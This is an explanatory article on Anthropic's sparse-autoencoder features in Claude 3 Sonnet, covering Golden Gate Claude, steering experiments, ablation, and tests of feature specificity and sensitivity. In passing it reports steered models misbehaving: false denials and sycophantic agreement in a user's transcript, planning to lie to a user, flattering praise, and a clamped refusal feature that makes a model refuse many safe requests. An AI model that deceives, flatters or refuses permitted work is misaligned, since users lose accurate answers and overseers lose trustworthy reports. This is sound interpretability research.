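The team prompted Sonnet in an ordinary chat format. When asked about its physical form, Sonnet normally replied that it had none because it was an AI model. With the bridge feature set to ten times its maximum activation, it answered, according to Anthropic's announcement of the study, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge… my physical form is the iconic bridge itself…".

The other example used the transit infrastructure feature, 1M/3. When this feature was set to five times its maximum activation, Sonnet mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have.

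In both cases the team described the feature based on the text that activated it, then clamped it in a conversation where it was inactive, so the result could easily have failed to match the description. But these are single examples that the team chose to print, and the study does not report how often the same clamp produced a similar answer to other questions. The public was soon able to try many more questions.

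### Golden Gate Claude

Two days after the study appeared, Anthropic put a steered version of Sonnet called Golden Gate Claude on its website for 24 hours. TestingCatalog, a site that follows new AI products, dates the announcement to 23 May 2024. Visitors could open the model by clicking a bridge logo, and Anthropic warned them that it might behave in unexpected, "even jarring" ways.

The announcement gives three examples. Asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Asked what it imagined it looked like, it would probably say the bridge.

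Users had similar experiences. In the 24 May blog post *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison describes asking the model for names for a pet pelican. It first suggested "Golden Gate", citing the bird's "striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables". In a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels, it gave instructions to wipe away any fog and pour the chocolate over the bridge, which would stay open to pedestrians while the chocolate dried.

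These answers still have the form the user asked for, a name with a reason and a recipe with steps. With the feature clamped, Sonnet mentioned the bridge's colour, cables, fog and pedestrians as well as its name, and applied these details to a pelican and a pretzel. So the later layers seem to have combined the added direction with the request and with other things Sonnet had learned about the bridge.

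At other times the model handled the request poorly. *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* (Mowshowitz, 2024) quotes a social media user called Jskf, who complained that the model was "actually misreading questions" and wished that Anthropic had provided a slider for the clamp's strength. The announcement does not give the strength used in the demonstration.

*Evaluating feature steering*, Anthropic's October 2024 follow-up, helps explain the complaint. It tested the same model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while steering 29 features related to social bias and politics. For all 29, accuracy held up at steering factors between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The bridge feature was not among them, but if the factors are in the same units as before, the original example's factor of ten is well outside that range. The follow-up also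 suggests that future work steer only the model's answer, not the user's question. Because the bridge feature was clamped on every token, including those in the question, the later layers processed a question about pretzels as if it were partly about a bridge.

Reactions to the demonstration ranged from delight to alarm. In *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024), a member of the UCSF NeuroAI Lab imagines someone using the same technique to make a model favour a particular politician. Anthropic had pointed out that its users cannot manipulate a model's features themselves, but that does not prevent a company from secretly steering its own model. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thought that much of the excitement came from people who had never heard of steering. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Nanda praised the size of the model and the abstractness of some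 of the features, but thought the work differed from earlier steering only in degree.

### How it differed from a system prompt and from finetuning

Two more familiar ways to make a model talk about bridges are system prompts and finetuning. A system prompt is text placed before every conversation, such as an instruction to pretend to be a bridge, and the model processes it like any other text. Finetuning is further training on examples chosen by the developer, and it changes the model's weights. The developer doesn't decide how each weight changes, so the finetuned model is as hard to interpret as the original.

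Golden Gate Claude was the same Sonnet model that Anthropic's customers were using, except for the vector added halfway through its layers. Its weights were unchanged, and it had no hidden instruction.

Anthropic calls this "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. The description fits where the change was made, since it affected one direction at one layer, but it fits the size of the change less well if the demonstration used around ten times the feature's maximum activation. Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that adding a vector in this way may produce internal states that are extreme or "ungrammatical" for the model.

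Golden Gate Claude also had no instruction in the text it was processing that could explain why it talked about the bridge. If a system prompt tells a model to do this, the model can read the instruction and report it as the reason when a user asks.

### Denials, apologies and a failed recipe

The user riceissa (2024) published a conversation from 24 May, *golden gate claude, round 1*, in which the model began by welcoming the user to the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked who it was, the model said that it was Claude, an AI made by Anthropic with no physical form, and added that it was "particularly fascinated" by the landmark. The demonstration therefore did not always make the model claim to be a bridge, though a stronger clamp or a different question might have produced that claim.

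When riceissa asked the model why it was obsessed with the bridge, it denied that it was. When asked why it kept mentioning the bridge, it replied, "You're absolutely right, I don't actually keep mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge", although riceissa had implied the opposite. It also said, falsely, that its first message had not mentioned the bridge.

Next, riceissa proposed a game in which the model could not mention San Francisco or the bridge for ten replies, and the model agreed. When asked how it was, it avoided both names but described low fog and wind blowing through the bay area. It named San Francisco in the following reply. In a later round, when asked where it was, it hinted at a bright orange colour and churning fog, then wrote that these showed it was nowhere near San Francisco. It finally placed itself on the Pacific coast with a view of the Golden Gate Bridge. When riceissa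 objected, it replied that it "clearly cannot resist" mentioning the bridge.

The instruction had some effect, since the model sometimes described scenery instead of using the forbidden names. Its concessions are poor evidence that it had noticed its lapses on its own, because they came after riceissa had pointed out each one. The model also wrote "you're absolutely right" even when nobody had made the point it was agreeing with.

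Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, an article about Anthropic's later research, gives a better example. A user asked for an apple pie recipe that left out the bridge. The model gave a few normal steps and then wrote that after 30 minutes of baking "the iconic orange bridge will come into view". It began a new paragraph with "Whoops, let me start over…" and said that it had no valid way to picture making an apple pie without the bridge. Nobody prompted the correction, although the model could still compare what it had written with the user's request.

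Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers on the Sonnet study, told Transformer that such behaviour helped inspire an experiment on whether models can detect a change to their own activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reported the results in October 2025. The researchers told a model that they might inject a "thought", added a vector for some concept to its residual stream, and asked whether it noticed anything. With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, sometimes before they had written anything from which they could have inferred it. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the public models reported one. Claude 3 Sonnet was also tested, but the two Opus models did best.

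Under the study's definition, a model's report counts as introspection only if the model could not have inferred it from its own earlier output. According to the study, a model steered towards one subject may recognise the obsession by reading the first few sentences it has written. The clamp did not affect Sonnet's early layers, so they would have processed such sentences normally. The apple pie correction does not meet the definition, because the orange bridge was already in the recipe when the model started over.

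## What does the steering show about what the feature means?

Templeton and colleagues used steering mainly to test their labels, which they had based only on the text that activates each feature. If a label also describes how Sonnet uses the feature, forcing the feature on in an unrelated conversation should produce matching behaviour. Forcing the bridge feature on did make Sonnet write about the bridge, and they regard such results as "compelling evidence" that their labels match how Sonnet uses the features.

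A badly wrong label would usually have led to a wrong prediction, so a correct prediction is some evidence for the label. The evidence is stronger if the prediction was specific and few other labels would have led to the same one.

### Predictions that could have failed

The most specific prediction was about the addition feature, 1M/697189. The team asked Sonnet for the output of a short program that multiplies 1 by 2, and it normally answered 2. With the feature clamped to five times its maximum, Sonnet answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. The answer 3 is what adding 1 and 2 gives, whereas a clamp that only disrupted Sonnet's arithmetic could have produced any wrong number.

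Steering the code-error feature changed Sonnet's output in both directions. When the team turned the feature up on a correct program that adds 1 and 2, Sonnet wrote an error message instead of the result. In that message, it wrote that Python cannot add two integers, which is false. When the team set the feature to −5 times its maximum on a program with the misspelt variable `rihgt`, Sonnet wrote 3, as if the typo were not there. Turning the feature up therefore made Sonnet write the text that normally follows failing code, rather than find a mistake. This fits the label "code that fails" at least as well as "bugs".

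Other published examples are less exact but also fit their labels.

| Feature | Clamp, as a multiple of the maximum | What Sonnet did |
|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities in code | 5 | Wrote C code that reserves one byte too few for a string |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | Called a user who claimed to have invented "Stop and smell the roses" an "unmatched genius" |
| Secrecy | 5 | Planned, in its working notes, to lie to the user |
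| Dialogue and assistants | −2 | Described itself as a person |

### What a successful prediction leaves open

Different labels can predict the same behaviour. In the conversation where Sonnet falsely agreed to forget a word, turning up the inner-conflict feature made the model repeat the word and explain that it cannot forget. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. The two steered answers alone would not be enough to tell which feature was about conflict and which was about honesty.

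Steering shows that a direction is enough to make Sonnet talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, but not that the direction represents only the bridge. Suppose a feature's direction has a length of one and combines 0.8 of a direction for the bridge with 0.6 of a separate direction for the 1930s, when the bridge was built. Clamping this feature to 150 would add 120 units of the bridge direction and 90 units of the 1930s direction. Sonnet would talk about the bridge and perhaps mention its construction, and a reader would probably attribute the historical details to Sonnet's knowledge of the bridge.

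The strength of the steering also limits what it shows about the feature's meaning. Setting the feature to ten times its maximum gives the later layers an input that ordinary text never produces. Those layers evidently respond by producing sentences about the bridge, but they might do something different, or very little, when the feature is at its usual level.

### Effects outside the label

In an October 2024 study, Anthropic looked for steering effects that the features' labels do not predict. It steered Sonnet with the 29 features for social bias and politics, mostly using factors between −5 and 5, a range that left the model's general knowledge intact. It measured the effects with BBQ, a set of questions that tests for nine kinds of social bias, and with multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration. The following changes occurred as the steering factor rose from −5 to 5.

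| Feature | Effect that the label suggests | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score up 10% | Age bias score up 13% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers up 50% | Anti-immigration answers up 21.6% |

A feature specifically about immigration changed the anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%, less than a fifth as much as the anti-abortion feature did. Yet the anti-abortion feature does not appear to activate on text about immigration. The team concluded that there is a "disconnect" between the text that activates a feature and the behaviour it causes. The estimates are noisy because the team drew only ten answers per question, but noise is unlikely to explain such a large difference between the two features.

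The gender feature's label also identifies the topic correctly but leaves the direction of the effect unclear. The bias score rose, although "awareness" of bias might suggest less biased answers. In the original study, setting the same feature to five times its maximum led Sonnet to complete a sentence about a nurse with "she" or "her" and to explain that most nurses have historically been women. That is a reasonable response to a feature about gender imbalance in professions, but it will still be scored as biased on a bias test.

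These side effects could come from second meanings in the features or from inferences that the model makes afterwards, and the steered answers look the same in both cases. In American politics, for example, people who oppose abortion are also more likely to want less immigration. If a feature represented only opposition to abortion, Sonnet's later layers could still infer the rest of a typical opponent's views from it. Anthropic likewise suggests that correlations between the concepts may be responsible for the side effects.

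O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a broader side effect in Microsoft's small Phi-3 Mini model. They had the model refuse to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, collected the features that were active in the refusal, and tested which of them increased refusals of other harmful requests. They then clamped the best one to 10 and 12, which are plain activation values and so not comparable with the multiples used for Sonnet.

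| Measure | No steering | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 58% | 91% | 96% |
| Safe requests refused | 6% | 41% | 68% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69% | 59% | 36% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70% | 36% |

The requests in the table come from a test set called Wild Guard. The model refused no questions on the knowledge and mathematics tests, so refusals cannot explain the lower scores. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, a poster on the same work by O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, reports a similar trade-off in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

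O'Brien and colleagues suspect that refusal features are entangled with the model's general abilities. Alternatively, a large enough vector in almost any direction might do similar damage. Anthropic's results somewhat support the second explanation, because all 29 features began to harm Sonnet's general knowledge at about the same strength, whatever their labels. Steering with random directions of the same length would help distinguish the two explanations.

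The range of usable steering strengths can be very narrow. One attempt to repeat the bridge demonstration used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a feature for the Eiffel Tower. When asked "Who are you?", the model described itself as a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and produced repetitive nonsense at 11. But when asked for business ideas, it didn't bring up the tower until the strength reached 11. The best compromise was about twice the feature's highest observed activation, far below the ten times used on Sonnet.

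Anthropic's team suspected that Sonnet needed such a strong clamp because a single feature has to make up for related features that stay at zero. If so, raising several Eiffel Tower features together should have worked much better than raising one, but in the same experiment, raising eight features from four layers brought only a marginal improvement. This counts somewhat against the explanation, although the eight may have been near-duplicates, whereas the features that accompany a landmark in normal text cover different aspects of it.

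### Seven comparisons with simpler vectors

A dictionary is not the only source of directions for steering. The usual alternative is the difference between a model's average activations on texts with and without a concept:

$$\mathbf{v}=\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{with}}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{without}}$$

If a vector calculated from a few example texts works as well as the feature, then successful steering is not special evidence for the dictionary. In an appendix, Templeton and colleagues compared the two in seven cases where steering with a feature had worked and one or two example texts had been enough to find the feature. They calculated a vector from the same examples and adjusted its strength by hand.

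In two cases, gender bias and agreement, the simple vector worked about as well as the feature. In the other five (secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine), only the feature produced a useful change. The team could not interpret any of the simple vectors from the texts that most activated them.

The comparison favoured the features, because the team included only cases in which steering with features had already succeeded. The team also judged the results by eye and did not search systematically over steering strengths. The larger limitation, which the team acknowledges, is the small number of examples. Two texts differ in many ways besides the concept of interest, such as wording and length, and a vector from a single pair includes all of those differences. If they vary independently from pair to pair, averaging over $n$ pairs shrinks them by a factor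 of about $\sqrt{n}$, so 72 pairs would make them roughly an eighth as large. The team wrote that with more examples, other methods might match or outperform features.

### A larger comparison

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested this with 72 examples of each kind. They sampled 500 concepts from the published labels of dictionary features for two Gemma-2 models and had a language model write texts with and without each concept. They then steered the Gemma models with each method while the models followed everyday instructions. Another language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean

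$$S=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{c}+\frac{1}{i}+\frac{1}{f}}$$

which counts as zero if any rating is zero. An answer that only repeats "bridge" therefore scores nothing, however thoroughly it includes the concept.

They also measured detection as the probability that a method scores a text containing the concept higher than one without it. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering, out of 2 |
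|---|---|---|
| Prompt that asks for the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of finetuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Dictionary feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary feature that best detects the concept in the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Prompting won easily, but we learn little about the feature's meaning from this, since models are already known to follow instructions such as mentioning bridges. The relevant comparison is between the features and a direction computed as the difference between averages. With enough examples, that direction steered better than the features did, so a direction does not have to come from a dictionary to produce a concept.

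The two bottom rows matter most for Anthropic's argument. Choosing features by how well they detected the concept raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. The linear classifier detected concepts almost perfectly but steered worse than either set of features. Detecting a concept and producing it are evidently separate properties. In one way this strengthens Anthropic's case, because the bridge feature's success at steering would have added no information if every good detector also steered well. But it also means that a few hand-picked successes are a poor guide to the millions of features nobody has steered.

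Wu and colleagues note that the low scores are partly due to the labels. A language model wrote them, and many describe a single word when the feature may represent something more abstract.

### Features that detect and features that produce

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explain the gap by distinguishing input features, which track patterns in the text a model reads, from output features, which promote particular words in the text it writes. They multiplied each feature's decoder vector by the weights the model uses to choose its next token, to list the 20 tokens the feature most directly promotes.

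The input score is the share of a feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience," raised the feature strongly, and measured how much more likely the best-placed token on the list became. If that token has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the score is the increase in

$$\left(1-\frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

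An input feature from layer 8 of a Gemma-2 model is most active on the word "primary". Raising it to high strength made the model write "school" over and over, as though the previous word had been "primary", rather than write about anything primary. An output feature from layer 22 promotes the word "hair", but other text activates it. Raising it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess, which would have been hard to predict from the text that activates the feature.

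High input scores were typical of the first half of the layers and high output scores of the last third, and few features scored highly on both. Features in the layers between tended to score low on both. Sonnet's dictionaries come from the middle layer, so the bridge feature may belong to neither group. But both scores count only individual tokens, so they could miss a feature whose effect depends on further processing. The answers about orange pelicans and foggy pretzels suggest that the bridge feature's effect depended on such processing.

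On the AxBench task with the larger Gemma model, dropping features with output scores below 0.1 raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. LoRA had scored about 0.6 at both layers. Even without the filter, Arad and colleagues' scores were higher than the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had obtained at the same layers, so the filter explains only part of the difference between the studies.

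*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) again finds that picking the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour is not the best way to steer towards it. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reach a result more favourable to Anthropic. Instead of automatic labels, they used tags that users of the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange had given their posts, such as "baseball". They looked for features active in most posts with a tag and few without it, which tests sensitivity as well as specificity, and kept the 50 best matches.

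With these labels and a separate strength for each feature, steering performed nearly as well as LoRA on several of the forums, though still worse than prompting. The method also included a filter based on the output score, but removing it made only a modest difference. So for the best-matched features, a label based entirely on activating text did predict the effect of steering. The bridge feature plausibly belongs in this group because its label is clear and well tested. A label such as "inner conflict" is harder to check against users' tags.

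Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to a model, but argue that successful steering can confirm a feature's label as the ground truth. That goes too far, because steering could also succeed with a direction that mixes two related concepts. O'Brien and colleagues say more cautiously that a feature mediates a behaviour if changing the feature reliably changes the behaviour, and add that this does not make the feature monosemantic.

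### Finding concepts that nobody specified

Defenders of dictionaries can accept that other methods steer better. A researcher has to choose a concept and collect examples of it before calculating a difference between averages. A dictionary supplies millions of directions, including some for concepts that nobody thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues consider this the main value of features, and say they steered Sonnet to check what its features do, not to compete with other methods of control.

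Scaling Monosemanticity gives the inner-conflict feature as an example of one the researchers had not expected to find. It also cites research on a model trained to play the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for directions that represent whether a square holds a black or a white piece, but the model actually represented whether the piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A classifier trained on the wrong distinction could easily have missed this, whereas training a dictionary doesn't require choosing a distinction in advance.

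Wu and colleagues agree that the better-performing methods in their comparison need concepts specified in advance, and suggest combining these methods with a dictionary. A researcher could use the dictionary to find a concept, then use labelled examples to find a better direction for it. But this makes accurate labels more important, because if nobody specified the concept beforehand, the researcher has only the label and no collection of examples to check it against.

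### Removing a feature at its normal strength

Ablation removes a feature where it is naturally active, which avoids the problem of unnatural strength. Setting the chosen value $c$ to zero in the clamping formula does this by subtracting the feature's contribution $a\mathbf{u}$ and adding nothing. If the model then does worse at exactly the tasks the label predicts, it must have been using the feature for them.

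Templeton and colleagues took the sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, removed every active feature in turn, one token at a time, and measured how much less likely Sonnet became to answer "Sacramento" rather than "Albany". The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. These match the steps a person would take to answer the question.

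The team then changed the question to one about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, where the expected answer begins with "Boston". The features for Bryant and the Lakers still had the largest effects, followed by features for sports rivalries, enemies and competitors. Removing the features for California or Los Angeles now made little difference, because the answer no longer depends on the state. This control, which the steering examples lack, shows that Sonnet used the California feature for a question about California and not for every question that mentions Bryant.

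A feature's activation was a poor guide to the effect of removing it. In the Bryant example and one about a character's emotions, the correlation between the two was only 0.12, compared with 0.81 for attribution, a quick gradient-based estimate of that effect. So the bridge feature's strong activation on a sentence about the bridge does not establish that Sonnet needs the feature to continue that sentence.

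Results were less clear in other examples, which used different prompts or different wrong answers for comparison. The features whose removal had a large effect were sometimes features for trivia questions or places in general, or features that merely reflected the input or output. The team suspects that in some of these cases the important computation happens before or after the middle layer.

Neither of the two examples involves the Golden Gate Bridge feature. A direct test would set it to zero while Sonnet answers ordinary questions about the bridge, such as its colour or the city at its southern end, and compare the loss in accuracy with the loss on similar questions about the Brooklyn Bridge. The same test would work with questions in Korean and with photographs. A large and selective loss would be better evidence for the label than conversations in which Sonnet claims to be the bridge,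 however many there were. A small loss would be harder to interpret, because Sonnet could answer correctly without a feature it normally uses. At least four other features are active on the bridge's name, and the reconstruction error, which the procedure leaves in place, may also carry information about the bridge.

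## Does a feature fire only on its concept, and whenever the concept appears?

Calling 34M/31164353 the Golden Gate Bridge feature implies that the bridge appears in the input whenever the feature is active (specificity) and that the feature is active whenever the bridge appears (sensitivity). Templeton and colleagues tested the specificity of the features for the bridge, tourist attractions, transit infrastructure and brain sciences. Strong activations fitted the labels, but weak ones often did not. Two months later, Anthropic tried to measure the sensitivity of the same four features. It found too little text about the bridge to test that feature, and the other three were inactive in most passages about their concepts.

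### Scoring a thousand activations

For each of the four features, the team took roughly 1,000 activations from the dictionary's training text. Claude 3 Opus scored each passage against the feature's label.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The label has nothing to do with the passage |
| 1 | The label is only vaguely related to the passage, or relates to a part far from the activating token |
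| 2 | The label is loosely related to the activating token, or relates to text near it |
| 3 | The label cleanly identifies the activating text |

The team checked some of the scores by hand. Passages that strongly activated a feature all matched its label well, and the scores fell as activation weakened. For example, the bridge feature fired weakly on other landmarks, the transit feature on through-holes, and the brain sciences feature (34M/9493533) on psychology and related philosophy.

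Dictionaries for other models show the same drift. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature that activates most strongly on nuclear weapons and more weakly on international conflict in general. Another activates most strongly on the Space Shuttle. One of its weaker activations is on the word "enterprise" in a text about the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise, which shares its name with a shuttle.

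### Five explanations for weak activations

Features become less specific at low activations. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature might be weakly active on a passage about Alcatraz, the prison island in San Francisco Bay. Templeton and colleagues suggest several reasons for this, only some of which are compatible with a feature having a single meaning.

| Explanation | What would be happening | Does the feature have one meaning? |
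|---|---|---|
| Graded confidence | Sonnet represents a small chance that the passage concerns the bridge | Yes |
| Related ideas | The feature is strong for central examples and weak for related ones | Yes, if the concept may have fuzzy edges |
| Imperfect dictionary | Training has merged two of Sonnet's concepts into one unit | No, though Sonnet may keep them apart |
| Interference | The direction for Alcatraz overlaps with the one for the bridge | The direction may, but the activation is ambiguous |
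| Slightly wrong label | The feature represents something broader, such as San Francisco landmarks | Yes, but a different one |

The content of the weak activations helps to narrow down the possible explanations. If the feature is responding to related ideas, the passages should be about neighbouring subjects, such as psychology for the brain sciences feature. Interference can come from any concept whose direction happens to overlap with the feature's, so some of the passages it produces should look unrelated. The through-holes could fit either explanation, or the label could be wrong and the transit feature could really represent ways through an obstacle.

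Graded confidence is harder to test because it concerns how later layers use the feature's activation. One could take an ambiguous passage, such as "We could see its orange towers from the ferry", and add details that make the Golden Gate Bridge more or less likely. If the activation represents confidence, it should rise and fall with the probability Sonnet assigns to the bridge when asked what the writer saw.

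The team was not too worried about the weakest activations. It had found that setting small activations to zero could improve specificity without substantially increasing reconstruction error, and it noted that the largest activations influence the model's behaviour most.

### Most activations are weak

In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, AIZI objects that most of the feature's activations are weak. AIZI estimates by eye from the study's chart that less than 10% of the bridge feature's activations, and possibly only about 1%, are strong enough to fit the label. The passage at the feature's median activation is irrelevant to the bridge under the study's rubric. AIZI compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid", which describes water only in extreme cases.

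A feature can look very specific and very unspecific at the same time. In an invented example, 1,000 of a collection's one million passages mention a certain bridge.

| Activation of the feature | Passages that mention the bridge | Other passages | Share that mention the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 198 | 2 | 99% |
| Weak | 102 | 1,698 | 6% |
| None | 700 | 997,300 | 0.07% |

This feature activates to some degree on 2,000 passages, of which only 300, or 15%, mention the bridge. Anyone who reads just the twenty strongest examples will conclude that it is a bridge feature.

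One of AIZI's co-authors, replying to *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, agreed that researchers shouldn't interpret features by their strongest examples alone, but proposed weighting each activation by its size. If strong activations average 10 in the invented example and weak ones 0.5, the weighted specificity is

$$\frac{198\times 10+102\times 0.5}{200\times 10+1{,}800\times 0.5}=\frac{2{,}031}{2{,}900}\approx 70\%$$

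Weighting makes sense for studying how the model computes its answers, because removing small activations changes the model's predictions less than removing large ones. But the small ones still have some effect, and in this example they supply almost a third of the total activation, so ignoring them would leave part of the feature's role unexplained.

The weighted figure is of little use for a safety alarm. AIZI imagines shutting down an AI system whenever a code-error feature fires too much, and expects too many false alarms. A higher threshold would reduce them but miss some real errors. With the invented numbers, if any activation triggers the alarm, 85% of alarms are false. If only strong activations trigger it, almost none are false, but it misses 802 of the 1,000 mentions.

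### Why sensitivity is harder to measure

In the invented example, 700 of the 1,000 passages about the bridge do not activate the feature, so its sensitivity is 30%. Reading more passages that activate the feature would not reveal this, because the missed passages are not among them. A researcher has to start from text about the concept and check whether the feature is active.

Templeton and colleagues had no unbiased way to generate text about a given concept. A language model asked for sentences about neuroscience will probably write typical ones and leave out many of the ways the subject comes up in practice. They also suspected that many features represent something more specific than their labels suggest. Such a feature would fail a test based on its label even if it responded perfectly to its actual concept. Their check on translated Wikipedia sentences had both problems, since it covered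 only one feature and a few sentences that name the Golden Gate Bridge.

In a short report from July 2024, which it presented as preliminary, Anthropic asked a model to recognise concepts in existing text instead of writing about them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens each and rated how relevant each snippet was to each of the four labels, from 0 to 10. The researchers then examined the highly rated snippets. They used a lenient criterion: a feature passed if it was active on even one token of a snippet.

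The features still mostly failed to fire on relevant passages. The brain sciences feature was inactive throughout a passage Claude had rated 10, about proteins that stop nerve fibres from growing through scar tissue. The tourist attractions feature was inactive in a passage about Angkor Wat, the temple complex in Cambodia, and the transit feature did not fire on a discussion of ring roads and tunnel-boring machines.

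The transit feature responds to tunnels elsewhere, so narrowing its label to "ways across or through an obstacle" would not explain why it did not fire on them here. The brain sciences case is easier to explain, since a feature for discussions of neuroscience books and courses might reasonably not fire on a technical passage about proteins.

The 160,000 snippets, about 20 million tokens in total, mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge too rarely to give a result. AIZI had suggested the simple alternative of searching a large text collection for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting the feature's activation at each occurrence. This would test only passages that name the bridge, but if the feature rarely fired even on those, that would be a serious problem for the label.

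The researchers also checked which features in the dictionaries were active in the most snippets about each subject. The three labelled features ranked in the top 0.1–10%, but many others were more sensitive. A feature for the history of tourist attractions, 1M/11480, was active in every snippet rated 9 or 10 for tourist attractions. For brain sciences, the most sensitive feature seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on human subjects, whether or not the experiments concerned the brain. High sensitivity alone is easy to achieve, because a feature that is active on all text is also active in every snippet about the subject.

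### Several features for one subject

Other features often covered part of what the labelled ones missed. For example, one feature tended to fire very close to the word "brain" where the brain sciences feature was inactive. Two Arabic features in the 2023 study complemented each other in a similar way.

Anthropic concluded that the sensitivity of one feature is a poor measure of how well the dictionary represents a concept. But if a dictionary describes the model faithfully, some combination of its interpretable features should account for each clear example of the concept, and the researchers could not find one for every example. They wrote that, in the worst case, the dictionaries may not cover the full range of what Sonnet knows about important topics.

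Feature absorption is a known cause of gaps. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a mathematics feature that stays inactive where a more specific algebra feature is active. The sparsity penalty favors absorption because one combined feature can need less total activation than two separate ones. Suppose a token involves both "tourist attraction" and "Angkor Wat", each with a strength of 1, along two perpendicular directions. Two separate features would have a total activation of 2. One feature whose direction combines both can reconstruct the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, which cuts the penalty by 29% without increasing the error.

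The general feature is then inactive on Angkor Wat, although Sonnet may represent the temple as a tourist attraction as clearly as any other. An accurate label would be something like "tourist attractions, except those that another feature already covers", which describes how the dictionary divides concepts among its features more than any concept in the model. Absorption does not always occur. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", a feature for famous landmarks was active together with the one for the bridge.

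Anthropic reported in August 2024 that when it searched for features with pairs of prompts, the features often missed some instances of their concept. A "flower" feature might be active on a description of one kind of flower but not another. Either the feature does not match the concept precisely, or the researchers' interpretation of it is imprecise.

To measure how serious this was, the team took a list of about a hundred concepts, from photosynthesis to sham elections, and had a model write two sentences for each, as similar as possible except that only one involved the concept. They then showed Claude the examples that activated a feature most strongly and asked it to predict which sentence had activated that feature. If a feature represents a clear concept, these examples should make the prediction easy. The test cannot measure how often features fail to activate when their concept appears,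 though, because it uses only pairs in which the feature was active on exactly one sentence.

### Testing features on text like their own examples

When a feature doesn't activate on text chosen to match its label, the feature may be missing some cases of its concept, or the label may be wrong. Tian and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by testing features without labels. For each feature, they collected 15 short excerpts that activated it and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new ones with the same shared traits and as much variety. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new excerpts that activate it.

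They applied this to a dictionary of about a million features for the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B at layer 12. Of 10,000 features, 2,061 met their conditions for the test, and most of these scored well on sensitivity. But of the 1,347 that looked clearest, with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) were active on no more than half of the new excerpts, even though the excerpts resembled the features' own examples, and 23 of those were active on no more than a fifth.

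To check that the features, not the new text, were at fault, people compared excerpts that had failed to activate a feature with excerpts that had activated it, without knowing which was which. They judged 79% of the failures to be indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the activating excerpts. Only one of the 62 failures seemed unrelated.

Sensitivity was lower in wider dictionaries, averaging 0.92–0.94 in those with 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. The decline remained when the researchers adjusted for how often features occur, and a similar decline appeared in a separate collection that covers seven types of dictionary. Among these types, the standard ReLU dictionary, which Anthropic used for Sonnet, had the lowest sensitivity on Gemma. The bridge feature comes from Sonnet's largest dictionary, which has about twelve times as many live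 features as the smallest. If the trend holds for Sonnet, gaps should be most common in that dictionary.

The averages are probably too favourable. To be tested, a feature had to activate at least 15 times in 2 million tokens, or about once in 133,000. Sonnet's largest dictionary has features for concepts about ninety times rarer than that. The researchers also excluded features that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples, which removed many that depend on longer contexts. This excluded 51% of the features in the 65,000-feature dictionaries and 79% in the million-feature ones.

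Tian and colleagues tested whether a feature responds to text that closely resembles its examples, and their average was around 0.86. Anthropic tested whether a feature responds to everything its label covers, and found that three labelled features missed most relevant snippets. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict, though the models, dictionaries and filters also differed. A feature can pass the first test and fail the second if it represents only a small part of the labelled concept. The label would then be misleading, but that would not make the feature polysemantic.

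### Concepts without a feature

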